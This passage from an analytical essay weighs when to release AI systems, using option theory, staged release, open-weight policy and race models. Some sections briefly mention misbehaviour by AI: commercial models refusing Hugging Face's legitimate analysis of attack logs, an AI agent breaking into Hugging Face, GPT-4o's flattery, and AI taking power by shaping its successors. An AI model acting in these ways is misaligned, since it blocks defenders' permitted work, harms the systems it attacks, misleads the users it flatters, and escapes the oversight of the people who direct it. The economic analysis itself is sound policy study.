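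They present Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, as a real case of such a trial, and say that people often found the idea implausible when they first presented the paper. The comparison is only partly right. Anthropic chose its partners to find and fix software flaws, so the release was reducing the danger as well as measuring it. The partners were also large organisations with their own security teams, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what the general public would do with the model.

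The result also depends on harm being proportional to the number of users. If an AI system makes people a little more polarised or a little worse at remembering things, a trial on 1% of the population does about 1% of the harm. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a single tester could cause most of the harm. For dangers like that, the developer has to choose its testers carefully, because limiting their number is not enough.

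Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible releases only briefly. They represent them by giving the second period no weight, and conclude that the regulator should approve any release whose expected benefits are at least as large as its expected harms. But this also removes the option of releasing the system later. In the two-period example, their rule would approve the release worth 6 units, even though waiting would yield 8. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's weights to be published would do better to start from Arrow and Fisher's argument.

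### Choosing the order as well as the date

Learning can determine when to take a step and also which of several steps should come first. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, studied this choice for Eastern European governments that were replacing planned economies with markets. A government could introduce all its reforms at once (a "big bang") or one after another, without knowing how well any of them would work.

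Suppose a government is considering a banking reform and a trade reform, and neither is worth having unless both succeed. Each costs 10 units to try. The banking reform has a 50% chance of success, and the trade reform has a 90% chance. Trying both at once, known as a "big bang", costs 20. If the government instead tries one first, it pays for the second only if the first succeeds. Starting with the trade reform therefore costs 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 on average, while starting with the banking reform costs 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. If the costs are equal, the government should start with the reform that is more likely to fail, because an early failure saves the cost of the other.

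The same reasoning applies to the tests before an AI release. If failing any one test would stop the release, the developer should divide each test's cost by its chance of stopping the release and run the test with the lowest ratio first. A quick test that costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of stopping the release has a ratio of 10. A long laboratory trial that costs 20 units and has a 50% chance has a ratio of 40, so the quick test goes first even though the AI will probably pass it.

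Political support can point to a different order. Dewatripont and Roland conclude that early reforms should create groups that want the later ones. The government in the example might therefore start with the trade reform, at an extra cost of 4 units, if exporters who benefited would then support the banking reform. Gradual reform may also be easier to start. In the earlier working paper of the same name, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) add that it may be harder to reverse. Under a big bang, businesses may delay investing until they see whether the reforms will last. Gradual reform can encourage them to invest sooner, which gives them a stake in keeping the reforms.

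Reformers want that result, but it is partly a danger for an AI developer, because customers' dependence on a model makes it harder to withdraw. In the two-period example, releasing now was clearly better when withdrawal had a 50% chance of working. If dependence cut that chance to 10%, waiting would be better. A developer that releases in stages should therefore estimate how easily it could withdraw the model at the end of each stage, not on the first day.

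### When learning favours less caution

The irreversibility effect is clearest for all-or-nothing choices such as publishing a set of weights. When a decision-maker can choose how much to do, and benefits don't rise in a straight line, the prospect of learning can favour doing either more or less now. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for telling which, based on how the value of doing slightly more now varies with what the decision-maker might later believe. Better information later is a reason to do less now if that relationship is concave (curving downwards), and more if it is convex (curving upwards).

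In one of Epstein's examples, discussed by Narain and colleagues, a company must choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can choose its number of workers afterwards. If the company expects to learn the price, it should buy fewer machines when workers can easily replace them and more when they can't, even though it won't be able to sell the machines. Many economists concluded from such cases that the irreversibility effect is unreliable.

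Narain and colleagues disagree, arguing that the irreversibility effect should mean a shift towards whichever choice leaves the most flexibility later, and that this is not always the smallest investment. On their definition, the effect holds in Epstein's example, and exceptions are unusual. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, one exception arises when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

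A more practical difficulty for AI developers is that safeguards also cost money, which a developer cannot recover once it has spent it. Suppose that in the two-period example the developer releases now and can prevent the later harm with a safeguard that costs 5 units. If it can install the safeguard as soon as it learns of the danger, it should delay the safeguard, rather than the release, until it learns whether the safeguard is needed. It will need the safeguard only 20% of the time, so waiting reduces the expected cost from 5 units to 1.

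But if the safeguard takes a full period to build, the developer has to start at once, which costs 5 units and avoids an average loss of 12. The option argument therefore supports Anthropic's early preparation of ASL-3 protections to the extent that they took a long time to build and test.

### Laws that are hard to repeal

Governments can also make decisions that are hard to undo. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered the common complaint that technology moves faster than the law by using the option argument against passing AI laws quickly. A regulator can act now or wait to use its authority until it knows where the problems are. The value of a new rule should therefore include its effect on the regulator's freedom to choose later, and a badly designed rule adopted in a hurry could leave people worse off.

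Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated. Consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases already apply to it, along with more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents. Many companies would like new legislation because clear rules reduce their legal risk, but Rinehart considers this a poor reason to write rules early.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely a government is to lift a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose a government bans the release in the two-period example until the evidence is in. Having no ban is worth 6 units. The ban is worth 8 if the government always lifts it when the model proves safe, but only $8v$ if it does so with probability $v$, so the ban is better than no ban only when $v$ is above 75%. If the ban can never be repealed, it is worth 0, which is as bad as a test that reveals nothing.

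Waiting preserves a government's own options, but it doesn't stop developers from publishing dangerous weights, which a later law cannot recall. Rinehart argues that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, but detection helps only if somebody can still act on the warning. The case for delaying a law is therefore much stronger if it covers hosted products, which a developer can change next month, than if it covers irreversible steps.

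Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, also treat regulation as a real option but lean towards acting early, because they think the potential harm from AI is so great. They would keep the law flexible by monitoring its effects and reopening decisions as evidence arrives, and they count expanding, revising and abandoning a rule as options alongside delaying it. A legislature can build in this flexibility by having a rule expire on a fixed date unless it is renewed. Repeal then requires no new vote, which raises $v$. But a rule people still need could lapse because the legislature is busy or divided, so the expiry date should come after the evidence is due.

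## When does waiting make the position worse?

In the two-period example, the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the model, and the only loss from waiting is one period's benefits. Real delays can be worse. Some harms appear only once people use a model, so waiting doesn't reveal them. While a developer holds one model back, its next model gets stronger, people die of diseases that better AI might have cured, and attackers look for another way to get the same ability.

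### Harms that only use reveals

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares two ways of finding out whether AI is harmful. With "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume, evidence comes with time. With "learning by doing", evidence comes only from use, and wider use produces more of it.

In Gans's model, a regulator chooses what share $x$ of potential users may have an AI system in the first of two periods. Full use brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if the system is harmful, damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The regulator starts with a probability $p$ that the system is harmful. If it is, use in the first period reveals this with probability $x$. If no harm appears, the probability falls to

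$$p' = \frac{p(1-x)}{1-px}$$

For example, if half the potential users try a system with a 40% chance of being harmful and nothing goes wrong, that chance drops to 25%.

Suppose $b$ is 10, $d$ is 30 and $p$ is 40%. Releasing the system to everyone has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2 in the first period. But the regulator also learns whether the system is harmful, and can then withdraw a harmful system or keep a safe one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 in the second period. The total is 4, so an immediate release is better than none, despite the expected loss in the first period. The regulator learns nothing by waiting, because nobody is using the system. If a laboratory could determine in the first period whether the system is harmful, waiting would be worth 6.

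In general, when the regulator can reverse the release and only use teaches it anything, releasing is worthwhile if

$$p < \frac{(1+\delta)\,b}{d+\delta b}$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model give a plus.) With equal weight on both periods, the limit in the example is 50%. Without any learning it would be a third.

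If users can't go back, everyone who adopts a harmful system in the first period is stuck with it in the second. The best share of users for the first period then changes:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | 58% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | 46% |
| 40% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |

Irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more careful, but a mildly pessimistic one may still want a partial release to learn from it.

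Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when conditions in the laboratory match those outside, as they often do for drugs, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. AI that writes essays might demotivate students at first and later give them new ways to learn, and a short trial would not show both effects. The flattery in GPT-4o was a harm of this kind, since OpenAI's tests missed it and it became apparent within days of use.

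The argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes. Millions of people could use a model harmlessly for a year before one of them built a weapon with it, so a year without incident would be weak evidence of safety, and the first clear evidence of danger might be the attack itself. A developer also can't limit published model weights to a fraction of the world. For such dangers, tests by a few trusted people are more valuable than wide use, even if the tests are imperfect.

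### Many small steps or one large one

Delay can also make new abilities reach the public more suddenly. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, warns about delays that apply only to public release. The developer's staff keep using the new model, partly to build the next one, so the gap between the best internal model and the best public one grows. Outsiders then have less time to understand each advance and prepare for it.

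Suppose a developer's best model gains 2 points a month on some test of ability. With monthly releases, the public gets steps of 2 points. If the developer releases nothing for eight months and then releases its newest model, the public gets 16 points at once. If it instead releases every version eight months late, the public is always 16 points behind but still gets steps of 2 points. The jump comes from skipping the versions in between. The essay considers such a steady lag, which would let selected defenders stay ahead of attackers, but warns that it would need discipline and cost a great deal of revenue.

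The essay focuses on the risk that AI will take power, for itself or for a small group. An AI that does most of a company's research could shape the goals of its successors, so a safety check just before public release might come too late. Earlier public release would let more researchers study the models and let governments see what AI can do.

Public release also has drawbacks, and the essay is tentative about how they compare with the benefits. It says the biggest is plausibly that public models help rival developers, who can use them for research or train on their outputs. On misuse, it judges that delaying release helps in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful after that. It recommends that developers delay public release only if they also slow development and internal use.

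The essay's example of Claude Mythos is less convincing. It suggests that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because a model at that level posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. But criminals could have used it to find unpatched software flaws and done severe harm short of a global catastrophe, so a developer with a stricter limit on risk would still have had reason to wait.

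### The cost in lives

By far the greatest harm anyone attributes to delay is loss of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, some of those deaths would result from waiting for a safer launch.

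The calculation counts only people who are alive now, which is a *person-affecting* view. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of failure below 97%, since even 3% of 1,400 years is 42.

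With the option to wait, the risk of failure starts at $p_0$ and falls as safety research continues. The launch time that gives people the most expected years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

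If the starting risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year ($r$ = 0.105), the best wait is about eight months. At that point the risk of killing everyone is still 18.6%. Another year of research would cut it by just under 2 percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

A starting risk of 50% would justify waiting 9.4 years. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, a starting risk of 20% would justify waiting 2.6 years. If it removed only 1% a year, the formula would justify launching at once, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

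Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the fast period and roughly halves the risk. If the system would otherwise take five years to build, with safety work removing 5% of the risk a year in the meantime, building it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years would be better. Bostrom's advice, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

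The length of the pause should also depend on test results. In one case, regular testing cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because the developer can launch early if the system keeps passing. The average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people can still expect to gain overall.

Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If developers pause too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later, when it matters more. A temporary ban might become permanent. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, which is the same danger of a jump, but on a larger scale.

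Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have mostly attacked its assumptions. In comments on the online version, Jan Kulveit objects that people care about things other than years of life, such as the world not ending. Another commenter, Habryka, argues that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Others point out that a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if it left most people in permanent servitude. Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to the commenters that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole of ethics and wanted to work out what one part of a wider view implies.

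That reply is fair, but then we can't use the numbers to decide when to launch. Bostrom showed in 2003 that counting future generations could justify very long delays, because extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. The arithmetic is troubling even if we count only people alive today. Bostrom notes that the risk of failure can be read as the expected share of people killed, so by the now-or-never calculation, the certain death of 96% of humanity would be acceptable if the rest lived for 1,400 years.

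The argument for moving quickly also assumes that a single launch would end most deaths. Delaying an ordinary model by a month postpones only a small part of any such benefit. The advice to pause late applies better to ordinary releases, because a developer can usually learn more from testing a finished model than from preparing for one that does not exist yet.

### Whom does restriction delay?

Even a delay with few downsides helps little if it holds back the wrong people. Commey models a developer that already has a system useful for both attack and defence. The developer can keep control of access, give the system to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with few restrictions.

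Those without access look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a comparable foreign model. Commey assumes that well-funded attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate $\lambda_S$ and ordinary defenders at a rate $\lambda_D$. At a rate $\lambda$, the chance of having one by time $t$ is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$. In the standard case, $\lambda_S$ is 0.95 a year and $\lambda_D$ is 0.70, so the average wait is about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders.

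After a year of restriction, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders. Publishing the system at the start would have given it to the other 39% of attackers and the other 50% of defenders. More generally, each group's average time with the capability, discounted at a rate $\rho$, is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\rho\,(\lambda_i+\rho)}$$

This rises with $\lambda_i$, so restriction gives attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when $\lambda_S > \lambda_D$.

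If defenders are the faster group, the result reverses. With $\lambda_S$ at 0.2 and $\lambda_D$ at 1.5, immediate publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year. The rates also leave out casual attackers and how useful the system is to each side. Casual attackers, who have little money or skill, may have almost no other way to get such a system, so publication gives them nearly the system's full benefit. Restriction can therefore favour well-funded attackers over defenders and still prevent more harm than it causes.

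An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused to analyse the real attack commands, apparently because their filters treated the material as an attempt to cause harm. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model it ran itself. This is one case, and Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long they delay defenders.

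Commey scores each policy by its benefits minus its harms, less the one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The standard case produces these results, in arbitrary units:

| Policy | Penalty for irreversible losses | Total value | Share of 2,048 test cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0 | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 0.38, postponed | −1.07 | 31.3% |
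| Open weights with safeguards at once | 0.38 | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions at once | 0.52 | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Defender-first is narrowly the best policy in the standard case, with a window of 1.72 years. Part of its advantage comes from discounting. At Commey's rate of 35% a year, postponing publication that long cuts the penalty from 0.38 to 0.21, although the copies are just as permanent once they exist. The window is also close to the model's two-year maximum, so its length is not a recommendation.

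No policy is best in every case. When there is little misuse to prevent, safeguards mostly hinder legitimate users, so publication with few restrictions is best. With moderate misuse, safeguards are worth having even if experts can remove them, because they still deter casual attackers. With more misuse, delaying publication becomes worthwhile. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and well-funded attackers are slow to find substitutes.

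The percentages in the table depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Widening the ranges raises controlled access's share of cases from 18.3% to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowers it to 7.7%. Assumptions about benefits and lasting losses matter at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes.

### How likely is a head start?

A defender-first window works only if defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at a constant rate $\mu$, attackers find a substitute at a rate $\lambda$, and the window lasts for a time $\tau$. The chance that defenders finish around time $t$ is $\mu e^{-\mu t}\,dt$, and the chance that attackers still have nothing by then is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives

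$$\int_0^{\tau} \mu e^{-\mu t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

This matches Commey's result and reproduces the paper's example of a nearly useless window, in which $\mu$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 4 and the window lasts a year. The chance of a head start is then 11%.

If defenders need three months on average, $\mu$ is 4 a year. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a three-month window gives them a 57% chance of a head start and a six-month window gives 74%. No window exceeds 81%, because in the other 19% of cases attackers get there first however long the public waits. Slower defenders do much worse:

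| Average time to put protection in place | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 4.8 months (Commey's standard case) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

With a six-month window, halving the average deployment time from 12 months to six would raise the chance from 32% to 52%. Doubling the window instead would raise it only to 44%. A developer may therefore gain more by helping its partners install patches than by giving them longer to do it.

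These rates are assumptions. Commey cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers found a substitute after 5.5 months on average, $\lambda$ would be about 2.2, and the chance for three-month defenders in a six-month window would fall from 74% to 62%. But the gap between release dates is a poor guide to $\lambda$, because some attackers steal a model sooner and others can't run one they have downloaded.

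The formula also describes a single deployment, but the selected defenders may protect only part of the software that attackers can reach, and some of their patches may not work. It assumes that the programme doesn't affect the attackers' progress, though the window itself makes it possible for a selected defender to leak the model to them.

### Preparing governments before they need strict rules

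Governments can also waste a delay. Winter and Bullock (2026) agree in *Radical Optionality* that strict AI laws should be postponed, but they want governments to spend the time preparing. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and learning to handle confidential information takes years. A government that starts only when a danger is obvious will probably act too late or rush through a bad law.

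They would have developers report safety tests and security measures to the government, protect employees who disclose serious risks, and pay for more government testing. They would also hire more specialists than current laws require. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5% chance of improving how a technology as important as the Industrial Revolution arrives justifies the expense.

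The rules should be easy to change. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated such a definition much faster than a legislature.

Supporters of immediate strict rules object that this approach waits for danger to appear. Winter and Bullock reply that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to undo their mistakes. Their example is a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

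Winter and Bullock also consider objections from people who fear too much government. These critics worry that officials with new abilities may look for reasons to use them, and that a government could turn its control over AI against its opponents. Winter and Bullock rely on oversight by elected bodies and deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They add that if private organisations regulated AI instead, a competent public office would still have to license and supervise them.

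The proposal is less clear about who decides that the time for strict rules has come. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. An agency with excellent information but no legal power might watch a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model while Congress debated. Winter and Bullock mention one solution, a rule that takes effect automatically when a stated condition is met. For irreversible steps, a legislature would need to pass that rule before anyone meets the condition.

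A developer's delay helps only under similar conditions. If nobody is working on protection, $\mu$ is zero and there is no chance of a head start, however long the window lasts. Commey recommends tying a window to results such as tested patches and protected systems, and reviewing it if a comparable open model appears or the promised work falls behind. If the patches are late and attackers still have no substitute for the model, extending the window can help. Once well-funded attackers have a substitute, an extension holds back only casual attackers and the remaining defenders, and the developer has to judge which group would do more with the model.

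## How do competitors change the best order?

In the two-period example, a developer that waits still has the market to itself when the evidence arrives. But a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. Suppose this happens with probability $p$, and the rival then takes all the benefit while exposing everyone to the same 20% chance of losing 60 units. The developer earns nothing and still expects to lose 12, so waiting is worth

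$$8(1-p) - 12p = 8 - 20p$$

Releasing now is still worth 6, so the developer does better by racing once $p$ exceeds 10%.

An early release is worth 6 to society whether the developer or a rival releases, so waiting is worth $8(1-p) + 6p = 8 - 2p$ to society. That is more than 6 for every $p$ below 1. When $p$ is 10%, the developer has no preference between racing and waiting, even though racing raises the chance of harm from 2% to 20%.

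The example assumes that both models are equally risky, that only the first release earns anything, that a second release adds no harm, and that $p$ doesn't depend on what the developer does. The developer also counts all harm as its own loss, whoever causes it. If it ignored harm from the rival's model, it would race only when $p$ was above 25%. Counting that harm makes the developer more willing to race, because waiting doesn't stop the rival from causing it.

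Competition also strengthens the case for taking a reversible step first. Hosting the model and publishing the weights later if they proved safe was worth 15. If a rival that publishes takes all of that benefit, the plan is worth $15 - 27p$, which is better than publishing at once when $p$ is below one in three.

### Cutting safety to win

Models of AI races usually start from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes that paper's model. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. A team that loses to a safe winner gets $1 - e$, where $e$ measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

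If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can afford a safety level of only

$$s = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With any more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and losing is worth nothing ($e = 1$), the chance of disaster is 70%. If losing is worth half as much as winning, it falls to 40%.

### Tan's pre-emption model

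Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies real-options analysis to two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The value of AGI, $V$, follows a process common in finance:

$$dV = \mu V\,dt + \sigma V\,dZ$$

It grows at an average rate $\mu$, with random movements whose size depends on $\sigma$. Greater uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable. Tan acknowledges, however, that this process does not drive the results, which come from comparing two payoffs at the moment of deployment. The leader, who deploys, gets $L$, and the follower gets $F$:

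$$L = (1-S)\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\,\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research. $D$ is the cost of a catastrophe to each country, $I$ is the cost of deploying, and $S$ is the follower's share of the prize. A country races when $L$ is larger than $F$. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it drops out, and the country deploys once $V$ reaches

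$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\,\pi}$$

For example, suppose $I$ = 10, $\pi$ = 80%, $D$ = 100 and $S$ = 0. Each country is willing to deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, although the leader breaks even only at 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because countries there deploy despite expecting a loss. Doubling $D$ raises the break-even value to 62.5 but leaves the trigger at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

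A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. In the example, if it puts its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 70%, deploying first appears to reduce its expected harm by 10 units. That offsets the entire loss from deploying, so the trigger falls to zero.

One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a liability that only the leader pays. A planner who counted the catastrophe's cost to both countries would wait until $V$ was 62.5, and a liability of $2D$, or 200, raises the trigger to that level. Because nobody could collect after a global catastrophe, Tan would make developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no developer or country could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller sums would still raise the trigger.

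The other remedy is to increase the prize for second place, for instance through a windfall clause, which is a promise to share exceptional profits. Giving the follower 40% also raises the trigger to 62.5. Sharing has a similar effect in the two-period example. If whoever releases must give the other a quarter of the benefits, the developer races only when $p$ is above a third. If they split the benefits equally, waiting is better for every $p$ below 1.

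### Does one developer's waiting reduce the danger?

The catastrophe drops out of Tan's comparison because someone deploys at that moment either way. In the two-period example, this is the case where $p$ is 1. If the rival might also hold back, the developer's waiting does reduce the total chance of catastrophe, and the size of the loss matters again:

| Chance that the rival releases first | Waiting is better if the possible loss exceeds |
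|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 10% | 60 |
| 50% | 140 |
| 90% | 860 |
| 100% | Never better |

A developer that is 90% sure its rival will release should still wait if the possible loss is large enough. Tan answers that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to accelerate. That may be true of some rivals, but it is an assumption about their behaviour that doesn't follow from the shared risk.

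Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let rivals respond to each other. Two companies choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. In the simplest case, disasters then arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$. The companies can keep pace with safety research, without any outside enforcement, if

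$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where $\alpha$ is how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability and $\beta$ how fast it shrinks with its rival's. If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing whatever the rival does is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both racing and restraint are stable. The companies prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it alone. So greater danger can make restraint easier, contrary to Tan's result. The leader's pause lowers the risk, and once the follower catches up, it has the same reason to stop.

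*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company's restraint might reduce the chance of catastrophe. In its model, three companies race from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, and each contributes a third of the danger. If all three race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one company almost stops its capability research, the others cut the share of their computing used for such research from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. A common rule that slowed all three equally would lower it to 6%. In this model, one company's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

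### Racing to an earlier release date

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies two companies whose models become better and safer the longer they work on them. In the main numerical example, the first to release gets 70% of the market, and quality after time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t}$. A company with no rival would release at time 2.40, with 91% of the maximum quality. The best date for society is only slightly later, at 2.64. With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, with 32% of the maximum quality. In this example, competition does much more damage than companies' neglect of harm to others.

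The companies themselves would gain from a joint delay. By Qi's formulas, each earns a discounted profit of about 0.21 in the race, but would earn 0.36 if they released together at 2.40. A company that released just before the other would earn even more, so promises to wait help only if others can see a breach and punish it. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause as evidence that a company won't keep a promise made alone when it faces competition. A large first-mover advantage also shortens the early stages of a staged release, because each limited stage gives up more of the market.

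Qi recommends a minimum safety standard, which could move both companies to the best date. Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period between announcement and release would backfire if the regulator froze the model during its review, because companies would announce earlier, with worse models. Qi's payoff formula does not support this, because the delay shrinks the leader's and the follower's profits by the same factor. The companies should therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public would get the same poor model later. A waiting period is useful only if the developer can improve the model during it or the review can stop the release.

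*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) examines a company's private choice between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes that are hard to undo. The company does best by waiting for a separate trigger before making each kind of change. It also publishes less about its model's performance just before a major change, when rivals and regulators would most want to know what it is doing.

### Commitments that depend on the rival

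Suppose both developers in the two-period example can release now or wait. If both wait and the model proves safe, they share the second-period benefit. If both release now, they share the benefits of both periods, and the harm is no greater than from one release. The developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 4 | −12 |
| Developer releases now | 6 | −3 |

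Releasing now is better whatever the rival does, yet both would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer can change the outcome by committing to wait as long as its rival does and to release at once if the rival breaks the agreement. If the developer reacts fast enough to share the benefits, the rival gets −3 from cheating instead of 6. If the developer has a probability $d$ of catching the breach in time, the expected value of cheating is $6 - 9d$. This is less than the 4 from waiting when $d$ is above 22%, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it usually fails to catch a breach in time.

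The threat is believable here because, once the rival has released, matching it improves the developer's payoff from −12 to −3. If a second release added to the danger, carrying out the threat would be worse for the developer, and the rival might doubt the threat. A false alarm could also start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices on their opponent's earlier choices. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, so an agreement may be most likely to break down when one side is losing.

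### Verification and joint limits

Secrecy makes conditional commitments harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see a rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys a model it has already built. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, companies can sustain restraint at a disaster rate of 0.75 if the lag is at most 0.27 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.9 the limit is 0.61, and at 1 or above there is no limit. An agreement that covers only public releases does not solve this problem, because a company can still build a lead internally.

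But information can also trigger a rush to deploy. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from deployment, since each can see that it has time. When one side gets close, the other may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine verification with sharing the prize, so the trailing side has less to lose by waiting.

If developers jointly limit capability research, each no longer has to guess what the others will do. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, making every company raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing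 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies respond by racing faster. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the chance to 4%.

### Keeping the option of restraint

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In one of his examples, the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%. A country that expects its competitor to rush has a strong reason to rush too, but if the competitor holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. It can then be stable for both countries to rush or for both to wait, as in a *stag hunt*, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

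Expectations of racing can therefore be self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) likewise argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-period example, a developer that races because $p$ is high may raise its rival's estimate of $p$.

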